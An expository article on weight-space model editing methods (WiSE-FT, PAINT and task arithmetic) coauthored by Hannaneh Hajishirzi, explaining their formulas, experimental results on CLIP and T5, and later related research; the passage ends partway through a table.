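# Editing models in weight space: WiSE-FT, PAINT and task arithmetic, coauthored by Hannaneh Hajishirzi

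## Fine-tuning, model weights and the three papers

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Changing that behavior usually means more training. Editing in weight space takes less computation. An engineer averages, adds or subtracts the corresponding weights of existing networks to get a network that behaves differently. Between 2021 and 2023, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington known mainly for research on language, coauthored three papers on how to do this and what it achieves.

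All three papers build on fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on data for a particular task. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning so that it stays reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) introduced PAINT, which uses the same average to improve a model on tasks where it is weak without making it worse at others. Later that year, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights as something that can be added to a model or subtracted from it. They proposed several uses for subtraction, including making a language model produce less toxic text.

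WiSE-FT appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, PAINT at the machine learning conference NeurIPS the same year, and *Editing models with task arithmetic* at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in 2023. Gabriel Ilharco, Mitchell Wortsman, Ludwig Schmidt, Ali Farhadi and Hajishirzi coauthored all three papers. Hajishirzi is listed eighth of eleven authors on WiSE-FT, fifth of eight on PAINT and sixth of seven on task arithmetic. The papers' claims are joint claims of all their authors, not statements of her personal views. She also supervised Ilharco, the person most closely tied to the series. Ilharco's doctoral dissertation, *Building the Next Generation of Multimodal Models* (2024), lists her and Farhadi as co-chairs of the committee, thanks both as advisors, and combines the three papers in one chapter with a related paper on averaging many fine-tuned models. In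 March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that she would leave the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, for Microsoft's Superintelligence team while keeping her university post. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire in May that she had joined.

### Weights, fine-tuning and CLIP

θ denotes the list of all the weights in a network, which number from millions to many billions in current models. Each possible list of values is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Training starts at a random point and moves in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training examples. Fine-tuning continues from the point where an earlier, much longer training run stopped, and it takes far less compute. In the PAINT experiments, Ilharco and colleagues typically fine-tuned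 for 2,000 steps with 128 images each, whereas they estimated that training a large image-text model from scratch can take hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

Most of the experiments in the three papers use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. At every training step, the researchers took 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that each image's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other 32,767 captions.

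A model trained this way can classify images into any classes a user can name. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and horses, the user writes the captions "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a horse". The text encoder embeds the captions, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the photograph's. In symbols, if g(x) is the embedding of image x and h(s_j) is the embedding of the caption for class j, CLIP picks the j with the largest inner product ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model has had no training on the task's own data. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest CLIP model matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on. But on MNIST, a collection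 of handwritten digits, the same model did worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, and people fine-tune CLIP to close gaps like this.

The caption embeddings also act as the network's final layer, so fine-tuning does not have to add a new one. The models before and after fine-tuning therefore have the same number of weights in the same positions, so one model's weights can be subtracted from the other's.

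### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on the data it uses, but not necessarily on slightly different data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and then tested it on five other collections that share classes with ImageNet but differ from it in some way. Such a difference is called distribution shift. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Contents | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
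|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs like those used for fine-tuning | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | a fresh collection made to imitate ImageNet | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 77.7 | 65.4 |

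The model gained almost ten points on ImageNet, but its average on the other five sets fell by almost five, from 73.4 to 68.6. Of those five, only ImageNetV2, the closest imitation of ImageNet, improved. Training just the last layer lowered the average less, to 72.6. An engineer who checks only accuracy on the target task could miss this loss and pick the worse model. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates (which control the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

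Fine-tuning also makes a model worse at tasks it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the small CLIP model ViT-B/32 separately on eight tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs, house numbers and land use in satellite images. Average accuracy on the task each model was fine-tuned for rose from 48.3% to 90.2%. Average accuracy on ImageNet, the control task that an edit should leave unaffected, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 forgot much less, with its ImageNet accuracy falling from 75.5% to 72.6%.

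### Task vectors

Both costs suggest that fine-tuning sometimes moves the weights too far, or moves them in a direction that serves one task at the expense of others. The task arithmetic paper supplies the notation for saying this exactly. Let θ_pre be the original weights and θ_ft the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector τ is their difference, taken weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

An edit multiplies τ by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and adds the result to the original weights:

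θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

With λ = 1 this returns the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0 the original. WiSE-FT and PAINT predate the notation and use a weighted average instead, in which a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 gives the share of the fine-tuned model. The two descriptions agree, as a line of algebra shows:

(1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft = θ_pre + α(θ_ft − θ_pre) = θ_pre + ατ

So averaging a model with its fine-tuned version means going part of the way along the straight line that joins them.

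Suppose a network has only two weights, and fine-tuning moves them from (0.40, −1.00) to (0.60, −1.10). The task vector is the difference, (0.20, −0.10). The point halfway between the two models, at α = 0.5, is (0.50, −1.05). Subtraction uses a negative λ, which moves the weights from the original model in the opposite direction along the same line. At λ = −0.5, they are (0.30, −0.95). Addition needs a second task. If another fine-tuning run from the same start ends at (0.35, −0.80), its task vector is (−0.05, 0.20), and adding both vectors in full to the original weights gives (0.55, −0.90), a point that neither run reached.

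This algebra does not guarantee that the network at the new point behaves well, so that has to be tested. In the experiments, the researchers chose α or λ by trying several values on held-out validation data. Each trial is quick because it requires no further training.

Ilharco and colleagues use "editing" for any intervention on a model after its pre-training. Much other work on model editing aims only to correct a single fact, such as the name of a country's prime minister, and leave everything else unchanged. A task vector is less precise, because it includes every change that fine-tuning on a whole dataset made throughout the network. Using one also differs from steering a model through its activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input. The task arithmetic paper cites steering work by Subramani and colleagues, who added vectors to the hidden states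 of language models, as closely related. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and has to be repeated whenever the model runs, while a weight edit is made once and produces an ordinary model that is the same size and takes no more computation to run.

### Why averaging two networks can work

There is good reason to expect weight-space editing to fail, because deep networks as a whole are not linear in their weights. If a model's output were a linear function of its weights, averaging the weights would average the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this happens when fine-tuning changes only CLIP's last layer. A tiny network shows how averaging can fail otherwise. Given a number x, it computes max(0, x) in one neuron and max(0, −x) in another, then subtracts the second result from the first, so its output is always x. The weights going into the two neurons are 1 and −1, and those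 coming out are also 1 and −1. Listing the neurons in the opposite order changes the weights to −1, 1, −1, 1, but the network still computes the same function. Averaging the two lists gives four zeros, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every x.

Large networks allow an enormous number of such reorderings, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one. *Model Merging* (2026) treats these symmetries as a primary obstacle to averaging independently trained models.

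Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how bad the problem is. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then computed the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. If it is close to zero (they allowed up to two percentage points), the networks are linearly mode connected. When the copies separated at the very start of training, every network except the smallest failed this test, and error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies began from identical random weights. When the copies shared the first part of training and separated afterwards, the barrier vanished. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for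 ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Fine-tuned models share far more than that, because they have all of pre-training in common. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet model twice on chest X-rays and, separately, twice on quick line drawings. In each case they found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, but they did find one between two models trained on the same task from random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in weight space, with a distance of 178 on clip art, against 822 for two models trained from scratch. The researchers concluded that pre-training leaves a model in a broad basin of low loss and that fine-tuning keeps it there. They also conjectured that a point between two solutions may lie nearer the middle of the basin and therefore do better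 on new data than either solution.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still ranks shared pre-trained weights as the most important factor in whether language models connect in this way. But a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) rewrote two independently trained models into equivalent forms that matched each other better, then averaged them. The barrier came close to zero for language models with 160 million weights and was small for models with billions. This rewriting requires its own optimization run, which models fine-tuned from the same original don't need. All the experiments in the task arithmetic paper use models that share an original. Such models are common. When the paper came out, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over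 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same version of the language model BERT.

The basin picture supports some of the three operations better than others. Neyshabur and colleagues connected two models that had both learned the same task. WiSE-FT and PAINT connect a fine-tuned model with the original, which has never trained on that task, and this is possible only because CLIP can attempt the task zero-shot. Wortsman and colleagues also observed high accuracy along that line, but left the exact shape of the loss around it as an open problem. Subtraction moves the weights outside the segment between the two models, and a low barrier within that segment is no evidence about the loss beyond it.

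## Averaging a model with its fine-tuned version: WiSE-FT and PAINT

WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, combines the original CLIP model's strength on sketches and odd scenes with the fine-tuned model's strength on ordinary ImageNet photographs. An engineer fine-tunes CLIP in the usual way, then averages the weights from before and after in a few lines of code. The fine-tuned model's share of the average is α.

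### Effective robustness and the main result

Accuracy on shifted images is hard to interpret by itself, because classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on sketches too. Wortsman and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Researchers collect many models trained only on ImageNet and fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

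ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference data, here ImageNet, and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted set. If β predicts 50% accuracy on the shifted set for a model that scores 65%, the model's effective robustness is 15 points. The curve becomes a straight line when each accuracy a is plotted as ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Among the more accurate models in the 2020 study, those well above the curve were mainly models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. CLIP without fine-tuning was the first model to be substantially above the curve on all five ImageNet shifts. Fine-tuning moves CLIP back toward the curve. The next table shows how averaging changes the percentage of correct answers for the large model ViT-L/14@336px.

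| Share of the fine-tuned model (α) | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The model halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights beats both models on all six test sets. Even a small move from the fine-tuned weights toward the original ones helps a lot. At α = 0.8, average accuracy on the shifted test sets already matches the original model's, and ImageNet accuracy is near its peak. Averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less risky, because even a rate that had damaged robustness gave a good model after averaging. An engineer can then tune α instead of the training settings.

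Averaging also helps on tasks where the original model is weak. One example is iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs with test images from new locations. The original model scored 15.5 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The fine-tuned model scored 39.9, and the equal-weight average of the two scored 46.1.

Setting α = 0.5 has drawbacks for some models, though. With ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP, it raised average accuracy under distribution shift from 75.0 to 78.4 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2 to 86.3. With BASIC-L, another model of this kind, the averaged model scored 83.4 under shift, far above the fine-tuned model's 76.3 but slightly below the original's 84.1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for engineers who know nothing about the images their model will be used on. The paper also reports results for an "optimal α" chosen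 using the test scores, so those results show what averaging could achieve rather than what an engineer should expect.

### Why the average can beat both models

The clearest explanation covers the case where fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Let g(x) be the image embedding, which stays fixed, and let W_pre and W_ft be the last layer's weights before and after. The averaged model's class scores are

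g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W_pre + αW_ft] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW_pre + αg(x)ᵀW_ft

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores, so averaging the weights gives exactly the same answers as running both models and averaging their outputs. Researchers have long known that this second method, called an ensemble, helps when the models make different mistakes.

The two models make different mistakes, and averaging tends to favor whichever model is right. Wortsman and colleagues measured each model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet, and the original had the larger margin on shifted data. Suppose the original scores a sketch 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the fine-tuned model scores it 2 and 3. The averaged scores are 3 and 2, so the prediction is "cat". When the two models disagreed, the original's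 answer prevailed more often on every shifted dataset except ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet.

This algebra fails when fine-tuning changes the whole network, which gave the best results. The paper offers two observations about this case but no proof. At every α tested, the averaged model's accuracy was at least the average of the two models' accuracies weighted by the same α, and at some α it exceeded both. Averaging the outputs of the two full networks produced a similar pattern with twice the computation, which suggests that the ensemble explanation also applies here, at least roughly.

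### PAINT: repairing a weak skill

WiSE-FT as first described produces an ImageNet classifier. Its last layer starts as CLIP's caption embeddings, but fine-tuning changes them to suit ImageNet's 1,000 classes. PAINT, short for patching with interpolation, keeps the text encoder and the caption embeddings frozen and trains only the image encoder. The patched model can therefore still classify images into any set of classes that a user describes in captions. In tests on handwritten digits, satellite images and scenes, Ilharco and colleagues found that freezing the last layer had a negligible effect on accuracy.

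With PAINT, the engineer also chooses α differently, keeping the value with the highest average accuracy on held-out images from both the task to repair and a control task, usually ImageNet. This requires labeled examples from a task the model should not forget, but the choice of control task mattered little. Replacing ImageNet with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 or STL-10 led to similar values of α.

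The researchers applied this to nine tasks, including recognizing car models, textures, traffic signs and house numbers. Patching ViT-L/14 on each task separately raised accuracy on that task by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The gains were this large partly because the researchers chose tasks on which a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings beat the original model by more than ten points. Patching took about one ten-thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the model, so it is far less demanding than the obvious alternative, retraining from scratch with the new data included.

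Patching worked less well on small models, which lost more accuracy on the control task. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights and internal representations of small models more than those of large ones. ResNets were harder to patch than transformers of similar size.

An engineer with several weak skills to repair can extend the method in three ways:

- Joint patching merges all the training data, fine-tunes once and averages once.
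- Sequential patching repairs one task at a time, starting each round from the last patched model.
- Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy of the original for each task and then averages all the copies with the original.

Joint patching worked best. A single ViT-L/14 patched on all nine tasks at once came within 0.5 points of using a separate specialized model for each task, on a combined score that weights the patched tasks and ImageNet equally. Sequential patching came close to this in large models, though forgetting accumulated as tasks were added. In the small ViT-B/32, sequential patching, which averages the weights after each round, raised the combined score by 11 points, while sequential fine-tuning without averaging lowered it by 4.6.

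Parallel patching did worst. With k tasks and one shared coefficient, its formula reduces to

θ = θ_pre + (α/k)(τ₁ + … + τ_k)

so with nine tasks the model receives at most a ninth of each task vector, a limit that adding task vectors removes. The shared coefficient also costs accuracy. For digits and satellite images together, trying every pair of separate coefficients on ViT-L/14 gave an average score of 90.9% across those two tasks and ImageNet, against 86.9% with a shared one and 70.7% for the original model.

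### Unseen classes and misleading labels

Because a patched model can still classify images into any set of classes, Ilharco and colleagues could test whether patching on some classes improves accuracy on others. They randomly split the classes of each dataset into two halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose in all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it rose from 79.9% to 87.2%. They also patched the model on images containing 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested it on images containing 3, 7 or 10, where its counting accuracy rose from 59% to over 99%.

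Transfer between different datasets was less reliable. It improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, by up to 19.2 points between two traffic sign datasets. In the eighth, patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45, another dataset of overhead images, by 1.3 points, even though patching on RESISC45 raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 10.2 points. EuroSAT has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, so patching on EuroSAT may teach the model less that transfers, but the paper does not test this.

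The experiment closest to a safety repair tried to stop CLIP from being misled by text in images. CLIP tends to classify a picture by the text in it, so a note with the word "dog" can make it classify a cat as a dog. Ilharco and colleagues digitally added wrong class names to photographs of scenes, in three fonts and eight colors, and patched the model to name the scene anyway. For a realistic test, annotators wrote wrong names on sticky notes, stuck them on objects and took 110 photographs. None of the objects or written names appeared among the training classes. For each photograph, the model chose between the object's true name and the written one. Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on this test by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

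On 110 photographs, a difference of 41 points is about 45 pictures, far too many to be explained by chance. But the task offers only two choices, so guessing would score 50%, and the photographs show only one kind of attack. Nobody in the experiment tried to find new labels that would fool the patched model.

### Averaging compared with gentler training

If fine-tuning moves the weights too far, an engineer could also move them less by stopping early, lowering the learning rate or penalizing distance from the original weights. The two papers differ on how these methods compare with averaging. In the PAINT experiments, averaging matched the trade-offs that the other methods reached, and its main advantage was that trying a new α needs no training, while the other methods need a new training run for each trade-off. In the WiSE-FT experiments, no training setting matched the curve that averaging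 traced; only other ways of averaging weights did.

Neither paper isolates the cause, but they test the averaged model differently. PAINT plots accuracy on the repaired task against accuracy on an unrelated one. Fine-tuning on house numbers does little to help on ImageNet, so the best realistic outcome there is to lose no accuracy, which stopping early can also achieve. WiSE-FT tests both models on the same classes in different styles. Each model has learned something useful for every image, so an average can beat both, as an ensemble does. The amount of training also differed. In the WiSE-FT comparison, fine-tuning made ten passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, processing about fifty times as many images as a typical PAINT run.

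The successful alternative, an exponential moving average, turns out to be closely related to WiSE-FT. After each training step t, the engineer updates a running average μ of the weights, using a decay rate d just below 1:

μ_t = d·μ_{t−1} + (1 − d)·θ_t

If an exponential moving average of the weights with decay d starts at the original weights, those weights still make up a share d^T of it after T steps. With d = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, that share is about 37%. The result is a WiSE-FT average with α = 1 − d^T, except that an average of the weights along the training run replaces the final fine-tuned weights.

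Penalizing distance from the original weights is also a kind of averaging, according to *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of models for molecules. In its analysis, the penalized solution mixes the original and fine-tuned weights with a different coefficient in each direction of weight space. The fine-tuned model's share is c/(c + δ), where c is the loss's curvature in that direction and δ is the strength of the penalty. The weights keep most of their change in directions that matter a lot to the new task and return toward the original in the others. WiSE-FT uses one coefficient for all directions, which is cruder but lets the engineer choose it after training.

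Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in pre-training, gave slightly better trade-offs than PAINT on digits and satellite images but worse ones on scenes. It also requires some of the pre-training data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP.

### How much of the robustness comes from CLIP's training data

WiSE-FT can only preserve robustness that the original model has. Sketches and paintings differ from the images in ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which contains plenty of both. CLIP may therefore seem robust partly because ImageNet is the wrong reference for measuring its robustness.

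Shi, Carlini and colleagues, including WiSE-FT coauthor Ludwig Schmidt, tested this idea in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They argued that ImageNet accuracy understates the ability of a model trained on other data, so β predicts too low a shifted accuracy for it, and any accuracy above that prediction looks like robustness. They instead predicted shifted accuracy from accuracy on both ImageNet and a test set drawn from the model's own training source. The table gives mean effective robustness, in percentage points, for CLIP models they trained on 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

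| Model | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned | −1.29 | 2.01 |
| WiSE-FT | 8.29 | 4.68 |

The original models' advantage disappears. WiSE-FT keeps a positive score, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 9.6 to 2.7 points. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as training data for a model made by averaging weights.

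A different experiment suggests that near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with a LAION training set of about 201 million images and removed the 8.3 million that resembled an ImageNet Sketch test image more closely than any ImageNet training image did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14%. But the remaining data still contained many less similar sketches, so the experiment does not show how CLIP would do on a style absent from its training data.

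These studies change the interpretation of WiSE-FT more than its usefulness. On many of the standard tests, averaging probably preserves what CLIP had already learned about sketches and paintings rather than giving the model a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images. Raising accuracy on such images from 68.6% to 76.9% is still useful. The choice of original model also matters. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of images. On wildlife photographs and tissue scans, WiSE-FT with CLIP still helped where other robustness methods often failed. Yet DINO, a model trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, did better than CLIP on both datasets when training images were scarce.

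### Newer methods and language models

Researchers still use WiSE-FT as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes MonoSoup, which reweights parts of the change that fine-tuning made. Averaging the original CLIP with a MonoSoup model gave better trade-offs than plain WiSE-FT on every dataset tested. Other methods alter the fine-tuning itself. FLYP, one of the baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), turns class labels into captions and continues training with CLIP's original objective.

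The basic effect also holds for a newer and larger model of CLIP's type. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one collection of birds had 71.6% accuracy on a held-out collection. Averaging the fine-tuned model equally with the original raised that to 82.3%, and raised accuracy on the first collection from 91.1% to 91.5%. But averaging is not always necessary. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of speech recognition, calls averaging with the original model "insurance we did not need". An earlier attempt in the same project averaged two fine-tuned models without the original and got a word error rate of 8.71%, between the two models' own rates of 7.95% and 9.18%.

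The WiSE-FT paper tested only image classification and named language as a direction for later work. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, applied a version of it to models that solve mathematics problems. Their concern was a loss of variety. As fine-tuning on worked solutions continues, a model's first attempt is right more often, but its repeated attempts become more alike. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

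Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@4 of 94%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has the same Pass@1, but its Pass@4 is also 50%. Long fine-tuning pushed models toward the second pattern.

Dang and colleagues averaged the final weights half and half with weights saved early in the same fine-tuning run, usually after the first of ten passes through the data. This early model had already learned a little of the task, whereas WiSE-FT proper uses the original model. The average kept most of the early model's variety and matched or exceeded the late model's Pass@1. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the averaged version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, did 5–7% better than the final fine-tuned one when a scoring model or a majority vote picked among its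 attempts. Making the model's word choices more random also restored variety, but it lowered Pass@1. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning and reached higher accuracy with less data. Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion weights and the largest used 7 billion. The researchers left possible limits at greater scale to future work.

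## Adding task vectors to combine skills

An engineer with several fine-tuned copies of one model can add their task vectors together and apply the sum to the original:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k)

The result is a single model of the original size, ideally with all k skills. The main obstacle is interference, the loss of performance when the vectors disturb one another's effects. In the earlier two-weight example, the task vectors (0.20, −0.10) and (−0.05, 0.20) sum to (0.15, 0.10), which raises the second weight even though training on the first task lowered it.

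Scaling the sum of the task vectors by a coefficient λ limits the damage from adding them. Ilharco and colleagues used one λ for the whole sum, tried 21 values from 0 to 1, and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Trying the same 21 values separately for each of eight vectors would have required testing about 38 billion combinations. Values of 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied a lot between sets of tasks, so they recommend tuning λ for each set.

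### Results on images and text

The image experiments used CLIP and the same eight tasks as the tests of forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues divided each combined model's accuracy on a task by the accuracy of a model specialized for that task. Models made by adding two task vectors averaged 98.9% on this measure. With all eight vectors available, the best combined model reached 91.2%, while a model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%. The combined model scores about eight points lower, but an engineer can build it without the original training data and add a ninth task later without another joint training run.

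Smaller models lose more accuracy when task vectors are added together. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) repeated the eight-task sum, and the combined model kept 88.8% of the specialized models' accuracy with ViT-L/14 but only 76.5% with ViT-B/32. The combined ViT-B/32 was still correct 71.4% of the time, up from 48.4% for the original model.

For text, Ilharco and colleagues tested task vectors from models that other people had released. They fine-tuned T5-base, a Google language model, on four language-understanding tasks, then tried adding the task vector from each of 427 compatible Hugging Face models to their own models. They used held-out data to choose which vector to keep and how much of it to add. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the individual tasks. This shows that other people's released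 weights can improve a model without the data used to train them, but half a point is a small gain from a search through hundreds of models. The test also had no control, such as adding random vectors chosen by the same search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from skills in the released models.

Public weights were more useful for building a model with two skills. The researchers took six released T5 models for tasks such as summarizing news, answering questions and judging film reviews, and added their task vectors in pairs. The combined models kept 96.7% of the specialized models' scores on average. However, all six came from one contributor to the site, and models from unrelated sources may have less in common.

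### Sums and averages

The formula for a sum can be rewritten to show how addition differs from PAINT's parallel patching:

θ_new = (1 − kλ)θ_pre + λ(θ₁ + … + θ_k)

where θ₁ to θ_k are the fine-tuned models. At λ = 1/k the original drops out, leaving a plain average of the fine-tuned models. Parallel patching with one shared coefficient stops there, at 1/9 or about 0.11 for nine tasks. The values that often worked best for sums, 0.3 to 0.5, are roughly three to four and a half times as large. This is only arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues did not offer it as the reason for parallel patching's weaker results, and no experiment in the task arithmetic paper isolates it.

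In most of these sums, the formula gives the original model a negative coefficient, so the result is not an average of the models. With eight vectors and λ = 0.3, for example, the coefficient is 1 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.4. The new weights then lie outside the region between the original and fine-tuned models, so the evidence that loss stays low between such models does not apply to them.

### Analogies between tasks

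Subtracting one task vector from another can isolate the difference between two tasks. If A is to B as C is to D, an engineer can estimate the vector for D without training on it:

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Ilharco and colleagues used this to build a model that could tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, using labels only from Amazon reviews. They fine-tuned T5 on the labeled Amazon reviews to get τ_C. They also fine-tuned T5 to predict text, which needs no labels, once on Amazon reviews (τ_A) and once on Yelp reviews (τ_B). The difference τ_B − τ_A should capture how writing on Yelp differs from writing on Amazon.

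| T5-base | Accuracy on Yelp | Accuracy on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the other site's labels | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Analogy | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the site's own labels | 93.4 | 93.2 |

The analogy closed most of the gap in both directions. For T5-large on Yelp it gained only 0.1 points, from 95.0 to 95.1. Such small differences deserve caution because the researchers tuned two coefficients, one for the sentiment vector and one for the text vectors. The settings they tried included 1 and 0 respectively, which reproduce the model trained on the other site's labels, so the analogy could not score below that model on the tuning data.

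A second experiment used photographs and sketches. To recognize sketched lions, for example, an engineer adds the vector for sketched dogs to the difference between the vectors for photographed lions and photographed dogs. The experiment applied this method to larger groups of classes and raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting a hundred labeled examples of the target group. Accuracy rose by about 6.3 points on sketches but only 0.5 on photographs. The results do not include a model fine-tuned only on sketches of the other classes, so training on sketches in general might account for much of the gain.

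### Why addition might work

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to 0 for most pairs of tasks. It was higher for related tasks, such as two collections of satellite images. They speculated that the vectors interfere so little because they are nearly perpendicular.

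Orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Nor is the angle between two task vectors what determines interference. For small changes to the weights, a network's output on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ_pre + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ₁·∇f(x) + τ₂·∇f(x)

where ∇f(x), the gradient, lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. If x belongs to the first task, the last term is the interference, and its size depends on the angle between τ₂ and the gradient. With τ₁ = (1, 0), τ₂ = (0, 1) and a gradient of (1, 1), the task vectors are perpendicular, yet the second changes the output as much as the first.

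The ensemble explanation for WiSE-FT may apply to addition too. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of vectors at λ = 0.5, which averages the two fine-tuned models' weights, and compared the result with averaging the two models' outputs. Across the pairs, the two methods' accuracies correlated at 0.99, and the ensembles did slightly better. This strongly supports the explanation for pairs at λ = 0.5. But methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers, and the eight-task sums give the pretrained model a negative weight, which an ordinary ensemble does not do.

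Averaging weights matches averaging outputs exactly when the linear approximation above is exact, and earlier work had suggested that this approximation nearly holds during fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the original weights and applying the same task vectors. If addition used only the linear part of the network, accuracy should have stayed the same. The table gives their results for ViT-B/32 with eight task vectors added.

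| Network | Average accuracy | Share of specialized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
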